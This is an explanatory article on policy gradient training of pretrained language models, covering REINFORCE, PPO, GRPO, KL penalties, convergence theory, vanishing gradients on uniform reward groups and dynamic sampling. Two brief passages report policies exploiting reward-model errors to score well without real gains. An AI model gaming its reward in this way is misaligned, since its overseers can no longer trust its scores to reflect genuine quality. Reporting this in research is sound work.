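# Policy gradient training of pretrained language models: what happens to the weights and outputs, and how far theory explains it

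## How a policy gradient changes a pretrained language model

Policy gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that train a system by scoring its actions and adjusting it to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Researchers first used them for tasks such as robot control and game playing, and developers of large language models now use them in a late stage of training. The first stage is pretraining, which adjusts a neural network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows, in which the network learns to imitate example answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring answers more probable.

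The score can come from a second network trained on human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a program that checks whether the answer is right, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Policy gradient training can improve a pretrained language model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced one of the most common policy gradient algorithms, reports that a model with 7 billion weights reached 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 51.7% on MATH, a harder set, after training on about 144,000 questions related to the two. The model also scored higher than it had before this training on every other benchmark tested. But no theory predicts how fast a given model will learn, which answers it will stop giving, which of its weights will change, or whether training will suddenly collapse. The basic algebra is short and already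 shows some of these problems.

### The policy, the reward and the objective

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Draw one token at random according to those probabilities, append it, and repeat until the model emits an end marker, and the result is a sampled answer. The probability of the whole answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

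$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers. The *base model* is the policy that reinforcement learning starts from, whether or not it has already had SFT.

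A reward function $r(x,y)$ gives each answer a number. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, averaged over prompts from a training set $\mathcal{D}$ and over the answers that the model itself would give:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big]$$

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $J$ is the model's accuracy with one try per question.

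Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two ways to set up the problem. Each token can be treated as a separate action, with the text so far as the state, or the whole answer can be treated as a single action. Classical reinforcement learning uses the token-by-token form, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For language models, the reward nearly always scores the complete answer, so practitioners set the discount factor to 1 and the choice of form makes very little difference. The mathematics is easier to follow in the whole-answer form.

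### Deriving the REINFORCE gradient

The pretraining loss is a smooth function of the weights, so software can differentiate it directly. In policy gradient training, the reward may come from a program that runs unit tests or compares a final number with an answer key, and software can't differentiate through such a program. The weights affect $J$ only by changing how likely the model is to give each answer.

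Take a single prompt and write the expectation as a sum over all possible answers, dropping $x$ to save space:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y), \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$$

The reward of a fixed answer doesn't depend on the weights, so the gradient (the direction in weight space in which a quantity rises fastest) passes over it. The trouble is that the sum on the right runs over more answers than anyone could list, and it isn't an average under the policy, so sampling from the model doesn't estimate it. The way out is an identity from school calculus, which the field calls the log-derivative trick. The derivative of $\log \pi$ is $\nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting that in gives

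$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big]$$

The gradient is now an average under the policy, so we can estimate it by sampling answers, computing for each the direction that would make it more probable, multiplying that direction by the answer's reward, and taking the mean. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is a sum of one term per token, and standard training software already computes each term. Williams introduced this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

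The estimate is right on average but very noisy. Suppose a checker gave 10 points for a wrong answer and 11 for a right one. Every sampled answer would get a strong push upward, with right answers pushed only slightly harder. Over infinitely many samples, the 10 points that every answer gets would have no net effect, because raising one answer's probability lowers the others'. In a batch of a few dozen answers, they wouldn't fully cancel, and the update would depend mostly on which answers happened to be sampled.

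The remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the *baseline*, from every reward. As long as $b$ doesn't depend on the answer sampled, the average gradient stays exactly the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and subtracting $b$ from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient. Practitioners can therefore choose $b$ purely to reduce noise. They usually use the average reward for that prompt. The difference $r - b$ is then called the *advantage*, and it measures how much better this answer did than the model typically does on that prompt. The update makes answers with positive advantage more likely and answers with negative advantage less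 likely.

In practice, the average must also be estimated from samples. A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out draws $K$ answers to the same prompt and uses the mean reward of the other $K-1$ as each answer's baseline, which keeps the baseline independent of that answer. Using the mean of all $K$ breaks this independence, but Lambert shows that the two advantages differ only by the constant factor $K/(K-1)$, so a small change in the learning rate (the size of the step along the gradient) compensates for the difference.

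### One step on three answers

To see what the gradient does to probabilities, strip the model down to a lookup table. Suppose only a handful of answers exist and each answer $a$ has its own adjustable number $\theta_a$, its *logit*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: $\pi_a = e^{\theta_a} / \sum_{b} e^{\theta_b}$. Differentiating the log-probability of a sampled answer $y$ with respect to $\theta_a$ gives $1 - \pi_a$ if $y$ is the answer $a$ and $-\pi_a$ if it isn't. Putting that into the REINFORCE formula and averaging over $y$ leaves

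$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi_a\,(r_a - J)$$

The gradient with respect to an answer's logit is the answer's advantage times its current probability. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) begins its analysis of the single-prompt case with this formula.

In this example, three answers have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0.5, 0 and 1. The expected reward is $J = 0.35 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.45$. The last column shows the probabilities after one gradient ascent step on the logits with learning rate 1.

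| Answer | Probability | Reward | Reward minus J | Gradient on logit | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mediocre and common | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.715 |
| B, bad | 0.2 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.09 | 0.180 |
| C, best and rare | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.104 |

The step raises expected reward from 0.45 to about 0.462, as intended, but nearly four fifths of the probability that B loses goes to A, the mediocre answer. A's probability rises by 0.015 and C's by 0.004. C's advantage is eleven times A's, but its logit rises only 1.6 times as much because the model produces C a seventh as often as A.

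The effect gets worse as the best answer gets rarer. If C started with a probability of 0.001, and B started with correspondingly more, the gradient on C's logit would be about 0.0006. This is why the speed of learning depends on *coverage*, meaning how likely the model already is to produce a best answer.

The three answers also show how much a baseline can reduce variance. If each update uses one sampled answer and no baseline, the variance of the estimated gradient, summed over the three logits, is about 0.146. Setting $b = 0.45$ reduces it to about 0.075, roughly half, without changing the average gradient.

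### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, especially for models that reason at length, which can write tens of thousands of tokens per question. Taking several gradient steps on each batch makes more use of those answers, but after the first step the current policy differs from the one that sampled them. Weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampling policy can correct for this. However, if nothing keeps the ratio near 1, the optimiser can make very large and destructive changes based on one batch.

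Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simple restraint. Their method, PPO, maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[ \min\big( \rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t \big) \Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

- $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the tokens in the batch.
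- $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the batch, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy now in training.
- $\rho_t$ is the ratio of their probabilities for token $y_t$.
- $A_t$ is the estimated advantage at that token.
- $\mathrm{clip}$ replaces a ratio below $1-\epsilon$ by $1-\epsilon$ and a ratio above $1+\epsilon$ by $1+\epsilon$.
- $\epsilon$ sets the width of the permitted band. Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2.

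Consider a token that had probability 0.30 when the model sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective increases as that probability rises to 0.36, then stays flat. If its advantage is negative, the objective increases as the probability falls to 0.24, then stays flat. Outside these flat regions, the token gets an ordinary policy gradient update. This includes cases where the probability has moved in the wrong direction, because the minimum then selects the unclipped term and the gradient pushes the probability back, however far it has moved.

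Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's ratio outside the band, but it doesn't prevent this, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens can push the ratio out. Clipping also has no effect on the first step of each batch, when every ratio equals 1 and the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. DeepSeekMath took only one step per batch, so clipping had no effect on its training. Lambert gives one to four steps as common practice. Clipping also has side effects that are hard to predict from the formula, most visibly when the rewards are random.

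Schulman and colleagues backed their choice with tests on seven simulated robot-control tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. With no restraint, the average score was −0.39, worse than random. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and the variants that penalised change instead of clipping scored between 0.62 and 0.74. These results are good evidence that some restraint is needed, but much weaker evidence that clipping is the best one for a pretrained language model, because the policies were small networks trained from scratch, with two hidden layers of 64 units. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an easily computed approximation to a *trust region*, an explicit limit on how far the policy may move per update. PPO's predecessor TRPO enforced such a limit but needed much more computation.

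PPO needs an advantage for every token, and it gets one from a second network, the value model, that learns to predict the reward still to come. For language models this second network is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because the reward arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* drops it. The method there, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares them with each other:

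$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$, which goes into PPO's clipped objective. If two of eight answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one of the eight is right, it gets 2.65 and the others get −0.38. If four are right, the right answers get 1 and the wrong ones get −1.

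Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Some researchers consider this a bias and omit the division. Lambert points out that omitting it gives less weight to a hard question on which one answer in the group happened to succeed, though that question may be the most useful one in the batch. GRPO also averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as a token in a 100-token answer. Dividing by answer length is an implementation habit and doesn't appear in the derivation of the gradient.

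The remaining ingredient is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, as an average log ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the base model. Training then maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. RLHF originally included this penalty because a learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and a policy that moves far from the reference can produce bad answers that score well.

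PPO implementations traditionally subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token before computing advantages. *DeepSeekMath* makes the penalty a separate term in the GRPO objective. Its estimate at each sampled token is $u - \log u - 1$ with $u = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, and is never negative. The paper used a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.04$, 64 sampled answers per question and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. An iterated version of the method also resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round.

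A penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.04$ leaves the policy a great deal of room to move away from the reference model. If the policy can take any form, the distribution that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer over a wrong one by $e^{25}$, about 70 billion. That figure is only a rough guide for GRPO, which applies its penalty per token and rescales the rewards.

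Many recent projects omit the KL penalty, which Lambert notes has become less common with the move to verifiable rewards. The objective in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) has no KL term, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) keeps one alongside a right-or-wrong reward. Two papers that report results with GRPO may therefore have optimised different objectives.

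### The natural policy gradient

An ordinary gradient step finds the best direction for a given distance in weight space. The *natural policy gradient* instead measures distance by how much the policy's output distribution changes. It multiplies the gradient by the (pseudo)inverse of the Fisher information matrix, $F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)^{\top}\big]$, which measures how sensitive the log-probabilities are to each combination of weights. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), which credits the observation to Kakade, shows that in a lookup table a natural step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta$ times the advantage to each logit, without the plain gradient's factor of $\pi_a$. Each probability is therefore multiplied by $e^{\eta (r_a - J)}$ and then rescaled so that the total is one. In the three-answer example, a natural step raises the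 best answer's logit eleven times as much as the mediocre one's, compared with 1.6 times for the plain gradient. With $\eta = 1$, the probability of C rises from 0.1 to 0.167 in one step. The new policy is also exactly the one that maximises expected reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy, so in this setting a natural step is the same as a strong KL penalty whose reference moves along with the policy. For a real network, the Fisher matrix has one row and one column per weight, so with billions of weights it is too large to store or invert. TRPO and PPO grew out of attempts to get some of the natural gradient's benefits with less computation.

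### How this differs from supervised fine-tuning

*DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of both SFT and GRPO as an average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over a set of answers, each weighted by a coefficient. SFT takes its answers from a fixed dataset and always uses a coefficient of 1, while GRPO samples answers from the current model and uses a coefficient that is essentially the advantage, which can be negative.

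Suppose an SFT dataset contains C, the best answer in the three-answer table. The gradient of $\log \pi_C$ with respect to C's logit is $1 - \pi_C = 0.9$, compared with 0.055 for the policy gradient. If the model gave C a probability of only 0.001, the SFT gradient would grow to 0.999 and the policy gradient would shrink to about 0.0006. SFT therefore pushes hardest toward answers to which the model assigns the least probability, whereas a policy gradient mostly redistributes probability among answers the model already gives.

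Because the model generates its own training data, each update also changes the next batch. An answer that becomes more likely is sampled more often, so its advantage contributes to more updates. If an answer becomes so rare that it stops appearing in the batches, training can no longer correct the estimate of how good it is. SFT has no such feedback loop because its dataset is fixed.

DeepSeekMath includes a comparison that isolates this loop fairly well. A model with 1.3 billion weights was fine-tuned only on its own correct answers. In one version, all the answers came from the initial model, while in the other they came from the model as it trained. The two versions did about equally well at first, when the current model still resembled the initial one, but later the version with fresh answers scored clearly higher on both benchmarks. The timing fits the explanation, though a result from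 one small model is little evidence of how large the benefit is in general.

SFT and policy gradient training also differ mathematically. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a simplified language model with a softmax layer on top of fixed features. The SFT loss for this model is convex, so gradient descent with small steps moves toward the lowest loss from any starting point. Expected reward is not concave for the same model, so it can have long flat stretches far from its maximum. This difficulty comes from the objective and would remain even if neural networks were much simpler.

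### What the theorems assume

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that gradient ascent on a softmax lookup table converges to the best possible policy, given exact gradients, a small enough step, and a starting distribution that reaches every state. The theorem doesn't bound the rate of convergence. Mei and colleagues proved that, for a single prompt with $K$ possible answers and a policy that starts out uniform, the shortfall in expected reward after $t$ steps is at most $5K^2/t$. From any other start, the shortfall still shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, but the constant depends on how small the best answer's probability gets during training. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports multi-step problems in which convergence takes exponential time or longer.

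For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, $K$ is about $10^{470}$, so the uniform-start bound gives no information until roughly step $10^{940}$. A uniform start would also mean a model that emits random tokens, while pretraining is meant to provide a better starting point. Huang and colleagues object that the guarantees in most of the earlier literature either require a uniform start or can't rule out a poor result from a good base model. Their own analysis starts from a base model, but its full guarantees still need the fixed-feature simplification and stylised versions of PPO and GRPO.

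The lookup table is also a large simplification, because changing the logit for one prompt in a table leaves every other prompt alone, while a real model uses one set of weights for all prompts. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives, for small steps, how an update on one sampled answer changes the model's output on a different prompt. The size of the effect depends on how similar the two contexts are, measured partly by the overlap between the feature vectors that the network computes just before its output layer. This overlap is large. Between distinct samples, the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B, two openly available models. When such overlaps are never negative, this part of the update raises the sampled token more than any other token, whatever the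 other prompt was about. The rest of the similarity measure, which depends on the network's inner layers, can distinguish more finely between contexts, so this result describes only one component of the change.

The theorems cover plain gradient ascent in exact arithmetic, but practitioners nearly always use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. As a result, the weights don't move in the gradient's direction even when the gradient is accurate. Practitioners also use clipping, and they usually store weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant decimal digits. They often generate answers with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, which can give slightly different probabilities for the same token under the same weights. Lambert concludes that recent empirical results with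 language models all tend to fall slightly outside what the proofs cover, and that engineers design their systems around what works.

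## Prompts on which the gradient vanishes

A policy gradient changes an answer's probability in proportion to its advantage. If all the answers a model is likely to give score about the same, every advantage is close to zero and training hardly changes the policy on that prompt. A model therefore learns as little from a question it always fails as from one it always gets right.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a theorem based on this observation and measured how much it matters in practice. Earlier theory had shown that the gradient vanishes when a softmax policy puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Language models rarely do that, because they can phrase a long answer in many ways. The 2023 theorem is more general, showing that the gradient vanishes if the model's answers all earn about the same reward,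 even when the answers differ.

### A bound on the gradient

For a single prompt $x$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem is

$$\|\nabla_\theta J_x(\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\, L\, \gamma\, \sigma_x^{2/3}$$

- $J_x(\theta)$ is the expected reward on the prompt, and the left side is the length of its gradient.
- $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers to the prompt.
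- $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer.
- $\gamma$ is the largest factor by which a small change in the weights can change the next-token logits, at any position in any possible answer.

The expected reward doesn't appear on the right side, so the gradient can vanish however far the model is from its best possible score.

The proof depends on the softmax. Next-token probabilities must add up to one, so raising one token's logit takes probability from all the others. The gradient on a token's logit therefore equals the token's probability times the change in expected reward from choosing that token. If all answers get the same reward, this change is zero at every position, and so is the gradient.

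A few unlikely answers may still score very differently, so the proof by Razin and colleagues separates answers whose reward lies within a threshold $c$ of the average from those further away. Chebyshev's inequality limits the total probability of the distant answers to $\sigma_x^2/c^2$, so they add at most $4L\gamma\sigma_x^2/c^2$ to the gradient. The rest add at most $2L\gamma c$. Setting $c = \sigma_x^{2/3}$ gives the bound.

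The bound is loose. Rewards between −1 and 1 already limit the gradient to $2L\gamma$, so the theorem gives a tighter limit only when $\sigma_x$ is below about 0.19. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a success rate of 1%, $\sigma_x$ is about 0.1, and the bound is only about a third lower than $2L\gamma$. The theorem shows that the gradient must vanish as $\sigma_x$ goes to zero, but not how small it is on a particular prompt.

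PPO has the same problem. Its gradient equals the plain policy gradient at the first step on each batch, and afterwards differs from it by an amount that depends on how far the policy has moved since it sampled the batch. By contrast, the SFT gradient usually stays large as long as the model gives the reference answer a low probability.

### Evidence from text tasks and small classifiers

Razin and colleagues looked for prompts with vanishing gradients in GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks, using two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base. They estimated each prompt's reward spread from ten sampled answers. Three of the seven datasets had many prompts with almost no spread and a low average reward: NarrativeQA (answering questions about a text), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and CommonGen (writing a sentence under constraints). The pretrained models often continued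 the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly all their answers received similarly low rewards.

They then trained the same starting models with PPO or with SFT on reference answers. Each dataset has its own reward function, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Pretrained model | After PPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
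| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| IWSLT 2017 (translation) | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| DailyDialog (conversation) | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

*Average reward on the training prompts.*

PPO did far worse than SFT on NarrativeQA and ToTTo and clearly worse on CommonGen, but it beat SFT on three of the other four datasets. The same pattern appears across individual prompts. On NarrativeQA, prompts with a larger initial reward spread tended to have larger changes in average reward under PPO (correlation 0.48), while SFT showed almost no such relationship (0.05).

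These results could also be explained by PPO never sampling a good answer, since text tasks have an enormous number of possible answers. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained a classifier to spread its probability evenly over several labels for each example, then fine-tuned it toward a single correct label. For 10% of the examples, this label was outside the original set, so every label the model was likely to choose earned the same reward.

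On these examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in 5,000 passes over the data, even with perfect exploration, while SFT quickly reached the maximum. Reinforcement learning reached a high reward on the other 90%. The pattern held for three different networks, trained on handwritten digits, small photographs and sentence pairs. It also held when a wrong label earned 0.5 instead of −1, so a low starting reward wasn't the cause.

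For a linear classifier, Razin and colleagues also proved that as the initial spread $\sigma$ shrinks, the time until the model prefers the right label grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$ under reinforcement learning, but at most as fast as $\ln(1/\sigma)$ under SFT. Reducing $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies $1/\sigma^2$ by 100 and $\ln(1/\sigma)$ by two.

### Why Adam doesn't help, and why a little SFT does

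All the main experiments used Adam, but its rescaling does not make up for a prompt's tiny gradient. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with almost no gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the other prompts. For the same reason, a higher learning rate does not help.

Razin and colleagues tested the obvious fixes on NarrativeQA, where default PPO reached a training reward of 0.101. They tried three higher learning rates, three higher sampling temperatures (which make the model's choices more random) and three strengths of a bonus for randomness. All nine runs scored lower than the default. Extra randomness makes the rewards vary somewhat, but there are so many possible texts that it rarely produces a good answer.

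Running SFT before PPO raised the reward to 0.537. SFT alone reached 0.493, which accounts for most of the gain, so this comparison is weak evidence about vanishing gradients. A better test used only 40% of the usual SFT steps and 1% of the labelled prompts. Before PPO, this model scored noticeably lower than the fully fine-tuned one, but afterwards it reached 96% of the reward that PPO achieved after full SFT. The short SFT phase also greatly reduced the number of prompts with almost no reward spread. This is fairly strong evidence that SFT helps partly by making rewards vary enough between outputs for the same prompt that reinforcement learning can learn from them, though the experiments used only small models and no rewards learned from human feedback.

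### Right-or-wrong rewards

Let $p$ be the model's success rate on a prompt, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the lookup-table model, the gradient on a right answer's logit is that answer's probability times $1-p$. Over all right answers, these gradients sum to $p(1-p)$, which is also the variance of the reward. The sum is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$, about 25 times smaller.

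Suppose a tabular policy chooses between one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer has probability $p = 0.01$. A plain gradient step with learning rate 1 raises $p$ to 0.0102. A natural gradient step of size 1, which is impractical for a large model, would raise it to 0.027.

Sampling makes the problem worse because a group of $G$ answers is *uniform*, meaning all right or all wrong, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Every advantage in a uniform group is zero, so GRPO gets no update from the group, apart from any KL penalty. At a success rate of $p = 0.01$, about 92% of groups of 8 answers are uniform, as are about 53% of groups of 64.

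In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded solve rates. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform. This share can change during training because the model learns to solve easy prompts and its answers become less varied.

A model can still improve on a prompt whose gradient is zero, because the same weights handle every prompt. Training on easier questions can raise the success rate on a hard one until some of its groups contain a right answer.

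### How dividing by the standard deviation reweights prompts

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation partly compensates for a small gradient. Bay and Yearick worked out the exact effect. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, GRPO's update for the prompt (before any clipping or KL penalty) is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average log-probability gradient of the right answers and $\bar{s}_-$ is that of the wrong ones. Without the division by $\sigma$, the factor in front would be $\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, the division enlarges every update, and enlarges it most when nearly all the answers in the group are right or nearly all are wrong.

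For very large groups, the typical update therefore scales with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead of $p(1-p)$, and GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate $p$. Bay and Yearick credit this result to earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The new objective rises more steeply near 0 and 1 than in the middle, so an improvement from 1% to 2% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%.

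With the small groups used in practice, the compensation is much weaker. The table shows the average update size in the simplest case, a prompt with one adjustable logit, relative to the size for a prompt that the model solves half the time. The figures follow from Bay and Yearick's formulas.

| Success rate | Uniform groups of eight | No division | GRPO, groups of eight | GRPO, very large groups |
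|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

With groups of eight answers, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards narrows the gap in average update size between a prompt with a 50% success rate and one with a 1% success rate from about 25-fold to 18-fold. It can't do much more, because a group whose answers all get the same reward produces a zero update, which division doesn't change. Getting within 5% of the large-group update takes 11 answers for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 69 for one with a 5% success rate.

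Bay and Yearick calculate from the Big-Math solve rates that the division raises the share of the gradient that goes to extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. Extreme prompts include those the model almost always solves, where there is little left to gain, so the extra weight isn't necessarily desirable. They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with a single logit, and GRPO improved the hardest prompts while the version without division stalled on them. This confirms the algebra, but because the simulated prompts share no weights, it can't show which version trains a better language model.

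### Reward models that separate answers too little

Learned reward models give graded scores, so exact ties are rare, but the scores can still be too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows up the earlier theorem by examining this case. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. But the gradient depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy ignores. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write.

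The 2025 paper proves that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The earlier bound wasn't enough to prove this, because a gradient that starts small might grow quickly. The new proof limits that growth by showing that low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small. For lookup-table policies, the paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast if it gives a clearly higher score to one good answer.

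To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with REINFORCE leave-one-out, using a strong existing reward model to stand in for true human preferences. They trained five imperfect reward models to imitate this model, and built a sixth that kept exactly the same rankings but shrank the differences between scores. All the rewards were on the same overall scale.

The sixth reward model had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the imperfect ones, and training with it raised the true reward much more slowly. After one pass over the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a model's reward variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own answers. The correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so the negative correlation with accuracy shouldn't be taken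 as a general rule.

In the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model beat training directly on the true reward, whose variance was only 0.256. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect models and sometimes fell, as the policy exploited their errors. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score for every language model, but it was inaccurate, and there was no matching gain in the true reward. The best reward model also differed between language models, since variance depends on which answers the policy gives.

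GRPO should be less sensitive to part of this problem. It divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, so shrinking all of those rewards by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. Leave-one-out doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages shrink with the rewards. Razin and colleagues nevertheless report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO.

### Discarding uniform groups

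The most common remedy for uniform groups is *dynamic sampling*, which *DAPO* (2025) introduced as one of four changes to GRPO. The trainer samples more prompts than it needs, discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. Without this step, fewer prompts in each batch contribute to the gradient as the model learns to answer more of them correctly every time, and the gradient becomes noisier. *DAPO* reports that the model reaches the same performance with less training when the filter is used. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) reports that the filter contributed more to DAPO's accuracy gain over GRPO than any of the other three changes.

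Dynamic sampling requires generating more answers. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, 15.75% of groups were uniform under GRPO. Dynamic sampling reduced this to zero and slightly improved the results, but it needed 1.866 times as many answers and about 40% more time per pass, so the project went back to GRPO. Replacing 15.75% of groups should in principle take only about 1.19 times as many answers.

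*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) also warns that papers using dynamic sampling usually count only the learning steps, though there may be several times as many sampling steps. Comparing methods by learning steps can therefore make dynamic sampling look more efficient than it is. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the extra computation doesn't guarantee better task results. Still, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends dynamic sampling as the one DAPO idea to adopt for maths.

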